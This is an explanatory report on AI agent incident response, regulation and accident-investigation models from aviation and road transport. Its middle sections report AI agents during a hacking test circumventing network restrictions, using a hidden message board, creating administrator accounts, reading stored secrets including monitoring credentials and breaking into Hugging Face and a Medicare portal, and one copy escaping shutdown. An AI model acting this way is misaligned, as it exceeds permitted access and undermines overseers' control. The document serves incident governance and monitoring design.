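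The ministry suggested that a reform might treat messages and social media posts differently from evidence generated by a computer system. The same distinction would be sensible for agents, because an agent's statement that the customer sent no report needs much more testing than a stored copy of her email. In the March debate, according to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron raised the harder problem of how people can make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. New court rules will help little unless they solve it. They would also have to apply in the civil courts, as Lord Arbuthnot asked, because disputes over insurance claims and dismissals are civil cases.

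### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* gives the purposes of these logs, which include identifying risks and letting deployers monitor the system. It specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. It does not mention prompts, tool results or the chain of thought, so companies will have to work out for themselves which of a hiring agent's events are relevant.

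The system's provider must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* describes the same minimum for deployers. Both periods can be longer, depending on the system's purpose and other laws. Six months is short compared with the time people have to sue. In Germany, for example, the usual limit is three years from the end of the year in which the claim arose.

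None of these duties applies yet, because the proposed postponement became law in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's summary. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

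The duties apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Under the regulation, this exemption also covers later units of the same type and model if one unit was sold before that date. A vendor that launches a hiring agent in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it without the required logs, as long as its design stays much the same. Agents change so often that the exemption may not last long, but nobody knows yet which updates will count as significant. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

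The kitchen claim would probably fall outside the rules. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance and doesn't mention household claims. An insurer could still keep the same records for its own protection.

The 2026 regulation gave the EU's AI Office one new power that could matter after an incident. The Office can now order companies to explain the systems it supervises directly, give access to them and retain any data it needs to check compliance. These systems include many whose provider also developed the underlying model. An order cannot preserve logs that were deleted before it arrived.

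## Responding to an incident

Good logs let a company reconstruct what its AI agent did, but responding to the incident is more urgent while the agent is still running. The company has to notice the problem, decide whether to stop the agent, contain the damage, preserve the evidence, find everyone affected, notify them, repair the fault and restart the work. Companies already do this after a cyberattack or a faulty product, but with an AI agent they usually have less time and may have far more people to find.

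### How much time a company has

A manager who makes 20 decisions a day and gets 5% of them wrong makes one wrong decision a day, or ten if nobody notices for ten working days. An AI agent that makes 2,000 decisions a day and gets only 1% wrong makes 20 a day, or 200 over the same period. To keep the total to ten, the company has to notice the problem and stop the agent within half a day.

An agent that makes d decisions a day with an error rate of e will make d × e × t wrong decisions in t days. A company that can tolerate H wrong decisions therefore has H/(d × e) days to stop it. For example, if the agent works around the clock, a fault raises its error rate to 10%, and H is 0.5% of d, the company has 72 minutes.

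The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, because one manager couldn't do its work. A hundred managers could, and with a 5% error rate they would make 1,000 wrong decisions in the ten days. The agent makes far fewer mistakes on average. But each manager's boss would have only 20 decisions a day to check, and the agent's mistakes may all come from one fault. That fault could keep causing mistakes until someone noticed it, though finding it would make them easier to trace and correct.

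### Noticing the problem

Nobody can read 2,000 decisions a day, so the agent's owner has to decide in advance what will raise an alarm. Spot checks are too slow on their own. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 decisions in half a day and ten are wrong. If staff check 100 at random, each wrong decision has a 90% chance of being missed, and the chance of missing all ten is about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. To bring that down to 5%, staff would have to check about 260 decisions, which at six minutes each would take 26 hours of work every half day. If they found a single mistake, they still couldn't tell whether the agent had a fault or had made an ordinary error.

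A program that counts unusual events is much cheaper. In the kitchen-ceiling case, document requests failed because the vendor had shortened the waiting time. If five requests a day normally fail and the number jumps to 100, the insurer will see about four failures an hour instead of one every five hours. A simple alarm could detect that increase the same morning. Counting helps less if the agent refuses the usual share of claims but refuses the wrong ones.

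The company will learn of some problems only from people. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Whoever answers the complaints line therefore needs a quick way to reach the agent's owner.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

In the best-documented case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a cybersecurity test. The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

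| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious network activity. Staff trace it to agents taking the test and decide not to stop them |
| 4 July | The agents' activity makes an internal software server unavailable |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that someone or something has gained administrator access to the server, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests |
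| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

People at OpenAI had noticed parts of the problem before July. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. The staff who handled the alert on 27 June also found the message board. Yet in early July, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response, who needed this information to make decisions, didn't know about the board or understand why it mattered.

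Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. By 16 July it had removed the intruder and reported the incident to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until about a week after the intrusion.

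OpenAI's alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at weekends, and the intrusion ran from a Saturday to a Monday. An office that closes on Friday evening can leave an agent unwatched for more than 60 hours. Hugging Face changed its own alerts so that a serious one now reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

### Deciding whether to stop the agent

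On 27 June, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can break into software, so suspicious network activity may have looked like part of the exercise. A company that uses agents for ordinary work has a similar difficulty, because a purchasing agent that suddenly places 60 orders may be faulty or may have found a good price.

Employers are usually right to hesitate before suspending a manager, because suspension embarrasses her, may turn out to be unfair and leaves her work undone. Pausing an AI agent only leaves work undone. After an alert, the company should pause the agent if p × L is greater than C, where p is the probability that the alert is real, L is the hourly cost of the harm if it is, and C is the hourly cost of the pause. If a pause costs an insurer £300 an hour in overtime and a real fault would cost £3,000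 an hour, the insurer should pause the agent whenever the alert has more than a 10% chance of being real, which will often mean pausing an agent that is probably working properly.

Some agents are disruptive to stop, such as one that arranges nurses' shifts. The deployer can reduce the disruption by keeping a manual procedure ready and practising it, which also makes the person on call less reluctant to switch to it.

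OpenAI's new rules reflect similar reasoning. Automated monitors read the agents' chains of thought and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, who may end the experiment. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

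Under the new rule, staff would need a reason to let the agents continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop them. This is an improvement, and probably matters more than faster alerts, since the staff in June had an alert, correctly traced it to the agents and still let the test run. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how its system would have rated the June alert.

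False alarms could also weaken the rule. Suppose a monitor checks a million agent runs, of which 100 are dangerous. If it catches 95% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will raise 95 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real, and staff who had dismissed the last 50 might check the next one less carefully. OpenAI is therefore right to reserve the pause for severe alerts, as long as it sets the threshold low enough.

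OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company was assessing its own monitoring and already knew what the agents had done. Even if the estimate is right, someone would have had to act on the page.

### Containing the damage

The security or IT team usually takes charge of containment, which means stopping an incident from causing further harm. If a manager caused the incident, sending her home and taking her keys achieves most of this. Containing an AI agent can take more steps, because it may have several copies running, passwords for other systems, tasks already scheduled and payments queued.

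The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A company needs a way to stop its agents that doesn't depend on systems the agents can reach.

Staff still had work to do after stopping the runs. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories the agents had used to send messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything running on that family of models was shut down. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, they found another version still running. The organisations that told EY they could halt an agent immediately should probably check whether that includes every copy of the agent and everything it has started.

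An insurer might be able to contain a faulty claims agent in ten minutes if someone has prepared for it. The person on call withdraws the agent's access to the bank account, holds its unsent letters and cancels its scheduled tasks. The agent can perhaps keep drafting decisions for staff to check, so that customers with good claims don't have to wait for the investigation to end. That wouldn't be sensible if the agent had been breaking into other systems.

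### Preserving the evidence

Containment can destroy evidence. Rebuilding a server removes whatever an agent left on it, and ending a session may erase the text the agent was working from. Staff should copy this evidence first unless the delay would allow serious harm. OpenAI did this reasonably well on 5 July, when it took the compromised server offline and kept its storage before bringing a new server into use.

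The legal department normally decides what to keep, and its first job is to switch off automatic deletion. It needs the same kinds of records as for a single disputed decision, but possibly for every copy of the agent. Others may ask for these records too. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

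Hugging Face used its own AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, in order to reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. METR later also used AI to read evidence.

Hugging Face first sent the log to leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. It advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need one. Few small companies will do so, but they could at least ask their security contractor whether it has.

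### Finding everyone affected

A manager who has made wrong decisions for ten days has made 200 decisions in total, which a colleague can check in 20 hours at six minutes each. In the same period the agent has made 20,000, which would take one employee 2,000 hours, or about a year, to check.

If the fault left a trace in the records, such as failed document requests, the company can search for that trace. It might find perhaps 300 cases, which staff could check in 30 hours. If the fault left no trace, the company can run the repaired agent on all 20,000 cases and have staff check those where the result differs from the original. If 600 differ, that is 60 hours of work. The repaired agent may still share some of the original's faults, so staff should also check a sample of the cases where the two agree.

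The department that normally makes these decisions should lead the search for the fault's effects. At an insurer, security staff can tell when the fault began, but claims staff know that a refused claim in March may also have raised the customer's premium in June.

OpenAI's search continued for weeks and found more intrusions by its agents. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) reported that, besides Hugging Face, the agents had used exposed passwords to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. In mid-August, while reviewing older activity, it found that one of its agents had entered Australian government systems in June.

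### Notifying people and the Medicare breach

The Australian breach began with a task close to ordinary office work. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had asked an agent to look into public spending on medicines. When the agent couldn't get the information, it tried other methods and gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government found no evidence that the agent had seen personal information. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, compared the portal's security to a fence that wasn't particularly high, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

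OpenAI's notification caused more anger than the breach. OpenAI's agent entered a Medicare portal on 18 June, and the company told the government on 10 September, 84 days later. It sent a five-paragraph email, signed "Best", to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian and others, gives enough dates to break the delay into stages.

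Nobody at OpenAI knew about the incident for about eight weeks, a delay that better monitoring would have shortened. After finding out, OpenAI was still investigating for nearly four more weeks. Staff at Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September, but they didn't tell the country's cyber intelligence agency until 15 September or contact OpenAI until 22 September. Their delay is a warning to others who receive such news, because even a prompt email does little good if nobody who checks the inbox treats it as urgent.

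OpenAI chose to wait during the middle period. It said it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A recipient can close the portal, change passwords or look for other damage without knowing the full story, though OpenAI's motive is understandable because a company that reports too early may have to correct itself. Hugging Face published its disclosure while still checking whether customers' data was affected, and advised users to replace their access tokens in the meantime. OpenAI itself informed Hugging Face the day it found the connection.

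Senior management usually decides when to notify, on advice from lawyers, who tend to favour waiting. Agreeing a rule for this before an incident would help. For example, a company could send a short notice to a named person, who confirms receipt, within 24 hours of finding that it has probably harmed someone, and send a full account later. The same approach would suit customers whose claims were wrongly refused, whether or not they have appealed.

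In November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties on AI companies that don't "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct consequences of the Medicare breach were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). White explains in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the proposed duties are for developers of the most advanced models. They may therefore not help someone harmed by a retailer's AI agent.

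### What companies must report by law

Three laws set deadlines for reporting AI incidents to a government. Sidhu and colleagues compare the laws' definitions, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives New York's deadline.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider, meaning the company that supplies a high-risk system under its own name | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | The market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise |
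| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
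| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | The same incidents as in California | The state, through an office in its Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

Article 73 may have little effect until the postponed rules for high-risk uses start to apply in December 2027. The Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

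Most of the harms that a business agent causes fall outside all three laws. In California and New York, the retail chain that dismissed the stockroom worker and the company whose agent paid £2 million to fraudsters would have nothing to report, because they don't develop frontier models. The agent's developer would have no duty to report either, because nobody died and the loss is far below California's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

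The European rule covers a little more. Dismissal and hiring are high-risk uses, so an agent that illegally rejected applicants because of their race could cause a reportable incident, but one that dismissed someone because of a wrong stock count probably wouldn't. Household insurance claims and purchasing aren't on the list of high-risk uses. Article 73 also doesn't require providers to report near misses, such as a dangerous fault they discover before it hurts anyone.

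Even the Medicare breach would probably have fallen outside the American laws, since it injured nobody. The Hugging Face intrusion is harder to classify. It caused no deaths, but California's law also covers deception that subverts a developer's controls, unless it happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. ExploitGym was designed to test hacking rather than deception, so the exception might not apply. OpenAI's lawyers could still argue that the deception didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

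Other laws require companies to report some of these incidents. If an agent emails customers' medical details to a stranger, European privacy law generally gives the company 72 hours to tell the data protection authority, as it would if a clerk had sent the email. But a company whose agent wrongly refused 200 customers £50 each usually has no comparable duty to tell a regulator.

Sidhu and colleagues describe an argument for making companies report every incident and near miss, because harms that look trivial one at a time can be severe in total. This would produce so many reports that officials might never read them, given that nearly every organisation in the EY survey had at least one problem or near miss in a year. A threshold based on the number of people affected would be more practical. Regulators would first have to decide whether one fault that leads to harmful refusals for 200 people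 is one incident or 200, which the paper leaves open. If each refusal were counted separately, none would look serious enough to report.

### Repairing and restarting

The restart on 7 July is probably the decision that OpenAI's staff most regret. Within two days of the alert, they had rebuilt the server, removed the shared password that the agents had misused, blocked the weakness that the agents had exploited and reported it to the server software's developer. That would have been a good response to an ordinary break-in. But the agents were still looking for ways around their restrictions, and on 8 July they reached the internet by another route.

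Asking how an agent did something can identify a technical weakness to repair, but someone also has to ask why the agent was trying to do it and whether it would try something else. In the kitchen case, the vendor could restore the longer waiting time in five minutes, but the agent would still treat any missing document as one the customer had never sent. The next fault in the document store would therefore produce another batch of wrongful refusals. The insurer itself has to change the instruction to treat missing documents this way, because the vendor didn't write it.

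The person who approves the restart shouldn't have targets that depend on the agent's output. They need to know the cause, see the agent correctly handle the cases it got wrong and similar ones, and confirm that the alarm that failed now works. The company can then restart the agent in stages, as it would introduce a new one. Monitoring has to continue even if staff spend 30 hours checking the first 300 decisions and find no mistakes, because an agent that makes 2,000 decisions a day could still be getting nearly 20 of them wrong.

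OpenAI was more cautious after the second stop. It didn't automatically allow even its lower-risk cybersecurity tests to resume, and it now clears each kind of work separately, with closer monitoring and restricted network access. It also plans to specify who may pause an activity, notify outsiders and approve a restart, which would have helped on-call staff in June.

It isn't obvious when an incident is over. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's reporting template includes an end date but doesn't define it, so a company could give the day it fixed the system or the day it remedied the harm. An insurer might repair its agent and then need another six weeks to reopen 200 claims and pay the customers. It would be sensible to keep the incident open until they have all been paid.

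## How other industries investigate accidents

When an airliner crashes, a government agency, rather than the airline, takes charge of the wreckage, recordings and interviews, and publishes what it found. Road transport, chemicals and health care have copied parts of this arrangement, with mixed results. By contrast, an insurer whose AI agent wrongly refused 200 claims normally investigates itself and decides how much to publish.

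### From notification to final report

The international rules for investigating aircraft accidents are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 civil aviation treaty. The United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO, keeps the annex up to date. The country where the plane crashed normally leads the investigation. It notifies the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the country where its operator is based, and each can send a representative. A country whose citizens died can send an expert to visit the scene and see the facts the lead country releases, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*.

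IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a chart from the airlines' trade association, gives the timetable for air accident investigations. The country leading the investigation issues a preliminary report of the facts within 30 days, sends a draft of the final report to the other countries for comment, and publishes the final version within 12 months if it can. Otherwise, it must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the crash. Some governments have ended investigations early or handed them to other bodies, so the report came late or was never published. ICAO is tightening the annex in response.

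In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974 because regulators might themselves have contributed to an accident, according to the magazine Airways. The president nominates the board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and they vote on the probable cause of an accident, according to NTSB (2024) guidance for companies.

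The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can enter an accident site, test the wreckage, and subpoena documents and testimony. Its investigation takes priority over those of other federal agencies unless the crash looks like a crime, in which case the police or the FBI take over. But it can't fine an airline or ground a plane, which only the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can do.

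### Help from the companies involved

The NTSB has about 400 employees and investigates between 1,200 and 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year (its own figures vary). It manages this by making the companies involved "parties" to the investigation, as it explains in *The Party System*. After an airliner crash, the parties might include the airline, the aircraft and engine manufacturers and the pilots' union. They send engineers who know the equipment, and they check the factual reports for errors.

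A manufacturer could steer the inquiry away from its own product, so parties can't send lawyers or help write the analysis. They can propose their own findings, but the NTSB puts these on the public record, where competitors and journalists can read them. The NTSB also excludes insurers and injured people's representatives, according to its slides on the system.

### Recorders, courts and recommendations

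A modern airliner carries one recorder for flight data and another for sound in the cockpit. Pilots were wary of being recorded at work, and the law protects them by barring the NTSB from publishing the cockpit audio. The agency can publish only a transcript of the relevant parts, and a court can order further disclosure only under tight restrictions.

Even aviation investigators can lose evidence. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The cockpit recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time after the landing, so it recorded over the emergency. Congress has since required 25-hour recorders on new airliners. Companies that delete an AI agent's logs after 30 days can lose evidence in much the same way.

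US law also bars the NTSB's final report, with its finding of probable cause, from civil lawsuits for damages. Claimants can generally use the investigators' factual reports, but they have to prove fault themselves. Without this rule, every party would have a strong reason to fight over the wording of the final report's conclusions.

The report ends with recommendations. The secretary of transportation has 90 days to answer those addressed to the department. Companies have no such duty, but the NTSB records their answers and publicly classifies them as acceptable or unacceptable. The NTSB counts roughly four in five of its recommendations as adopted. That is a high rate for advice that nobody has to follow, though many of them must have been cheap or something the company had already decided to do.

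### Why investigators don't assign blame

Under Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Blame makes prevention harder because a mechanic who fears prison will say as little as possible, and investigators need to know what she did. It also tends to end an inquiry too soon. Once everyone agrees that the mechanic forgot a bolt, nobody asks why the bolt was easy to forget or why the inspection missed the mistake.

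Aviation uses a compromise called just culture, because never punishing anyone would be unfair to passengers. A 2014 EU regulation defines it as a culture in which people are not punished for acts in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. Many organisations also recognise a middle category of risky habits, and respond by coaching the employee and looking at what encouraged the habit.

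Suppose an employee has to approve an AI agent's refusals of claims, and she misses a wrong one because she has 72 seconds for each. That is an honest error. If she stops opening the claimants' documents because her whole team has stopped, that is a risky habit. If she writes a script that clicks "approve" and goes home, that is reckless. A common check is to ask whether a colleague with the same training would probably have done the same thing. If so, disciplining her won't do much to prevent it from happening again.

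The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has argued that who draws the line between honest and reckless errors matters more than where it is drawn. An employer that judges its own staff's errors can call an embarrassing one reckless.

### Near misses

In December 1974, a TWA jet crashed into a hillside near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots but had no way of reaching TWA's.

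The FAA set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over in 1976 as a neutral collector. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports and now receives around 100,000 a year. NASA's analysts read each report, telephone the reporter if something is unclear, and then remove the names. They send out alerts about urgent hazards and publish a monthly bulletin.

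Pilots who report get limited immunity. If the FAA later finds that a pilot broke a rule, it won't impose a fine or suspension if the pilot

- reported to NASA within ten days;
- didn't break the rule deliberately;
- wasn't involved in an accident or a crime, and wasn't unqualified to fly;
- hasn't been found in violation in the previous five years.

When a pilot reports a minor mistake, the FAA may waive the penalty, but the violation still goes on the pilot's record. This is a clever bargain because the FAA gives up a few penalties and everyone else gets a warning. However, the reports can't show how common a hazard is, since nobody knows how many pilots didn't report it.

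Collecting near-miss data is useless if nobody acts on the pattern. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The FAA already had data in which the NTSB later found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when helicopters and airliners there came within one nautical mile of each other and within 400 feet vertically, or about 13 a day.

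### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The criminal case ended with the conviction of the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. In a separate investigation, the NTSB also examined Uber.

Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the last few seconds. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Uber hadn't designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the car determined that a collision was imminent, but Uber had set it not to brake hard if braking would only make a crash less severe. The car relied on Vasquez, who was looking down at her phone until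 about a second before impact.

The Volvo had its own emergency brakes, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems could interfere with each other. In simulations with those brakes on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) is a standard method that helps investigators look beyond the last person who could have prevented an accident. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed it from work on US military aviation. It sorts causes into four levels, as Ezell and colleagues explain in their work on AI agents. The table applies HFACS to the NTSB's findings.

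| HFACS level | What happened in Tempe |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Vasquez was streaming a television show and not watching the road |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | She was alone, at night, on a route she had completed 73 times in autonomous mode, with a system that usually needed no help |
| Unsafe supervision | Uber had removed the second operator from its cars. It filmed operators but rarely checked the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at hers |
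| Organisational influences | Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan |

Each level suggests a different remedy. Dismissing Vasquez would address only the level in the top row. Uber's occasional checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in under a year, so her replacement might well have broken it too.

HFACS makes it easy to compare hundreds of accidents, but it has no natural category for the software's own mistakes or for Arizona, which let Uber test without a safety-focused application process. CAST, a method from the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, handles both better. The investigator diagrams everything that was supposed to keep the system safe, including the software, the operator, Uber's managers and the state, then asks what each was meant to control, what information it had and why its action made sense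 at the time. CAST takes longer than HFACS, and its results are harder to count.

The NTSB still named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's failures as contributing factors. The consultancy Visual Expert found this surprising, because the NTSB accepted that people who monitor automation lose concentration. That criticism seems fair. The ranking has no legal effect, but newspapers quote the probable cause first, and readers can easily mistake it for a verdict.

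Prosecutors considered the narrower question of criminal liability. *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian's Self-Driving Car Death* (Meyer, 2019) reports that in March 2019 a county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and recommended further investigation of Vasquez, the backup driver. She was later charged with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge gave her three years' probation. *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (NHPR, 2023) reports that her lawyer blamed Uber for putting her in the car without a second employee, and that the prosecutor answered that she had "one job and one job only".

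Between the crash and the NTSB's final report, Uber put a second operator back in each car, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and made Volvo's emergency brakes available during tests. Because these changes came before the report, the NTSB doesn't deserve all the credit for them, but the criminal case would not have required any of them.

### What incomplete disclosure cost Cruise

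On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but struck her. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over as programmed, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's staff met regulators the next day. According to a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, but those at the meetings didn't mention it. They relied on a video to show it, and a poor internet connection interrupted the video at some meetings. Cruise's written reports to the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also left out the dragging.

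On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed the company had withheld this information. Within two months the chief executive had resigned, and Cruise had dismissed nine other executives and about a quarter of its staff. It later paid $112,500 to a state regulator, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 to settle a federal criminal charge, after admitting it had submitted a false report. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the taxis in December 2024.

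The penalties come to about $2.1 million, far less than the loss of the business. General Motors blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding, so it might have given up the business anyway. But the software fault was fixable, and within about five weeks Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct it. A human driver had caused the first collision. If Cruise had described the dragging at the first meeting, it would probably have had a difficult month but avoided a criminal charge.

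The most detailed public account of the crash came from Cruise's lawyers and the engineers they worked with. The NTSB's list of *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, updated in April 2026, contains two completed cases and two ongoing ones, none involving Cruise. The NTSB must investigate every civil aviation accident but chooses which road crashes to examine.

### The NTSB's findings on automated cars in 2026

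In March 2026 the NTSB reported on two crashes in which Ford cars in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at over 70 mph, killing three people in total. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) gives the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes and links it to overreliance on the automation. One driver was looking at the navigation screen, and the other was drunk and probably using a phone.

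The findings on Ford's monitoring system matter more for anyone who relies on a human overseer. A camera checked whether the driver was watching the road, but a brief glance up reset the warning timer, so a driver could look away repeatedly without being warned. The system also couldn't distinguish watching the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. A company that measures whether its approvers have opened a file could similarly mistake opening it for reviewing it.

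No federal rule requires cars with partial automation to record what the automation was doing. Ford's cars also didn't send the company an alert when an airbag went off, so it learned of the crashes late, and the government's database of such crashes is probably incomplete. The NTSB recommended mandatory recording and automatic crash notification. Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures", according to KVIA, a Texas television station. That doesn't contradict the criticism, which was mostly about design choices.

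Recorded data can also show that the automation was not at fault. In July 2026, the NTSB found that a Tesla driver had overridden the car's driving system by pressing the accelerator all the way down before crashing into a house in Texas and killing a 76-year-old woman (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*).

Another case involves a human approval. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was loading children. The taxi sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus, according to the preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the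 cause of this incident or of one eleven days later, when a Waymo taxi struck a nine-year-old in Santa Monica.

Waymo said that by mid-November 2025 it had updated all the affected cars to stop them passing school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after that, and that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix was adequate. If other incidents resemble the one in Austin, the company may have fixed the software but not a fault in how its assistants answer questions.

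### Chemicals and health care

The US Chemical Safety Board is a smaller agency modelled on the NTSB. It investigates explosions and leaks at industrial sites and issues recommendations, but can't fine anyone. Its best work is as good as the NTSB's. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, the board found that operators had overfilled a tower, and it also traced the accident to years of cost cutting and worn-out equipment.

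The US Chemical Safety Board has only a few dozen staff and a budget of about $14 million a year, roughly a tenth of the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB). It has had long backlogs, and for part of 2020 and 2021 only one of its five seats was filled. Congress told it in 1990 to require companies to report accidents, but it didn't issue the rule until 2020, after a court ordered it to. Donald Trump's first administration repeatedly proposed closing it, and his second did so again in 2025. The board has fewer powerful defenders than the NTSB because a chemical fire mostly frightens the people who live nearby, while a plane crash frightens everyone who flies, including members of Congress.

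England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which took its present form in October 2023, gives witnesses stronger legal protection. What staff tell its investigators goes into a "safe space", and in most cases even a coroner needs a High Court order to see it. Organisations that receive its recommendations must reply in writing but don't have to comply.

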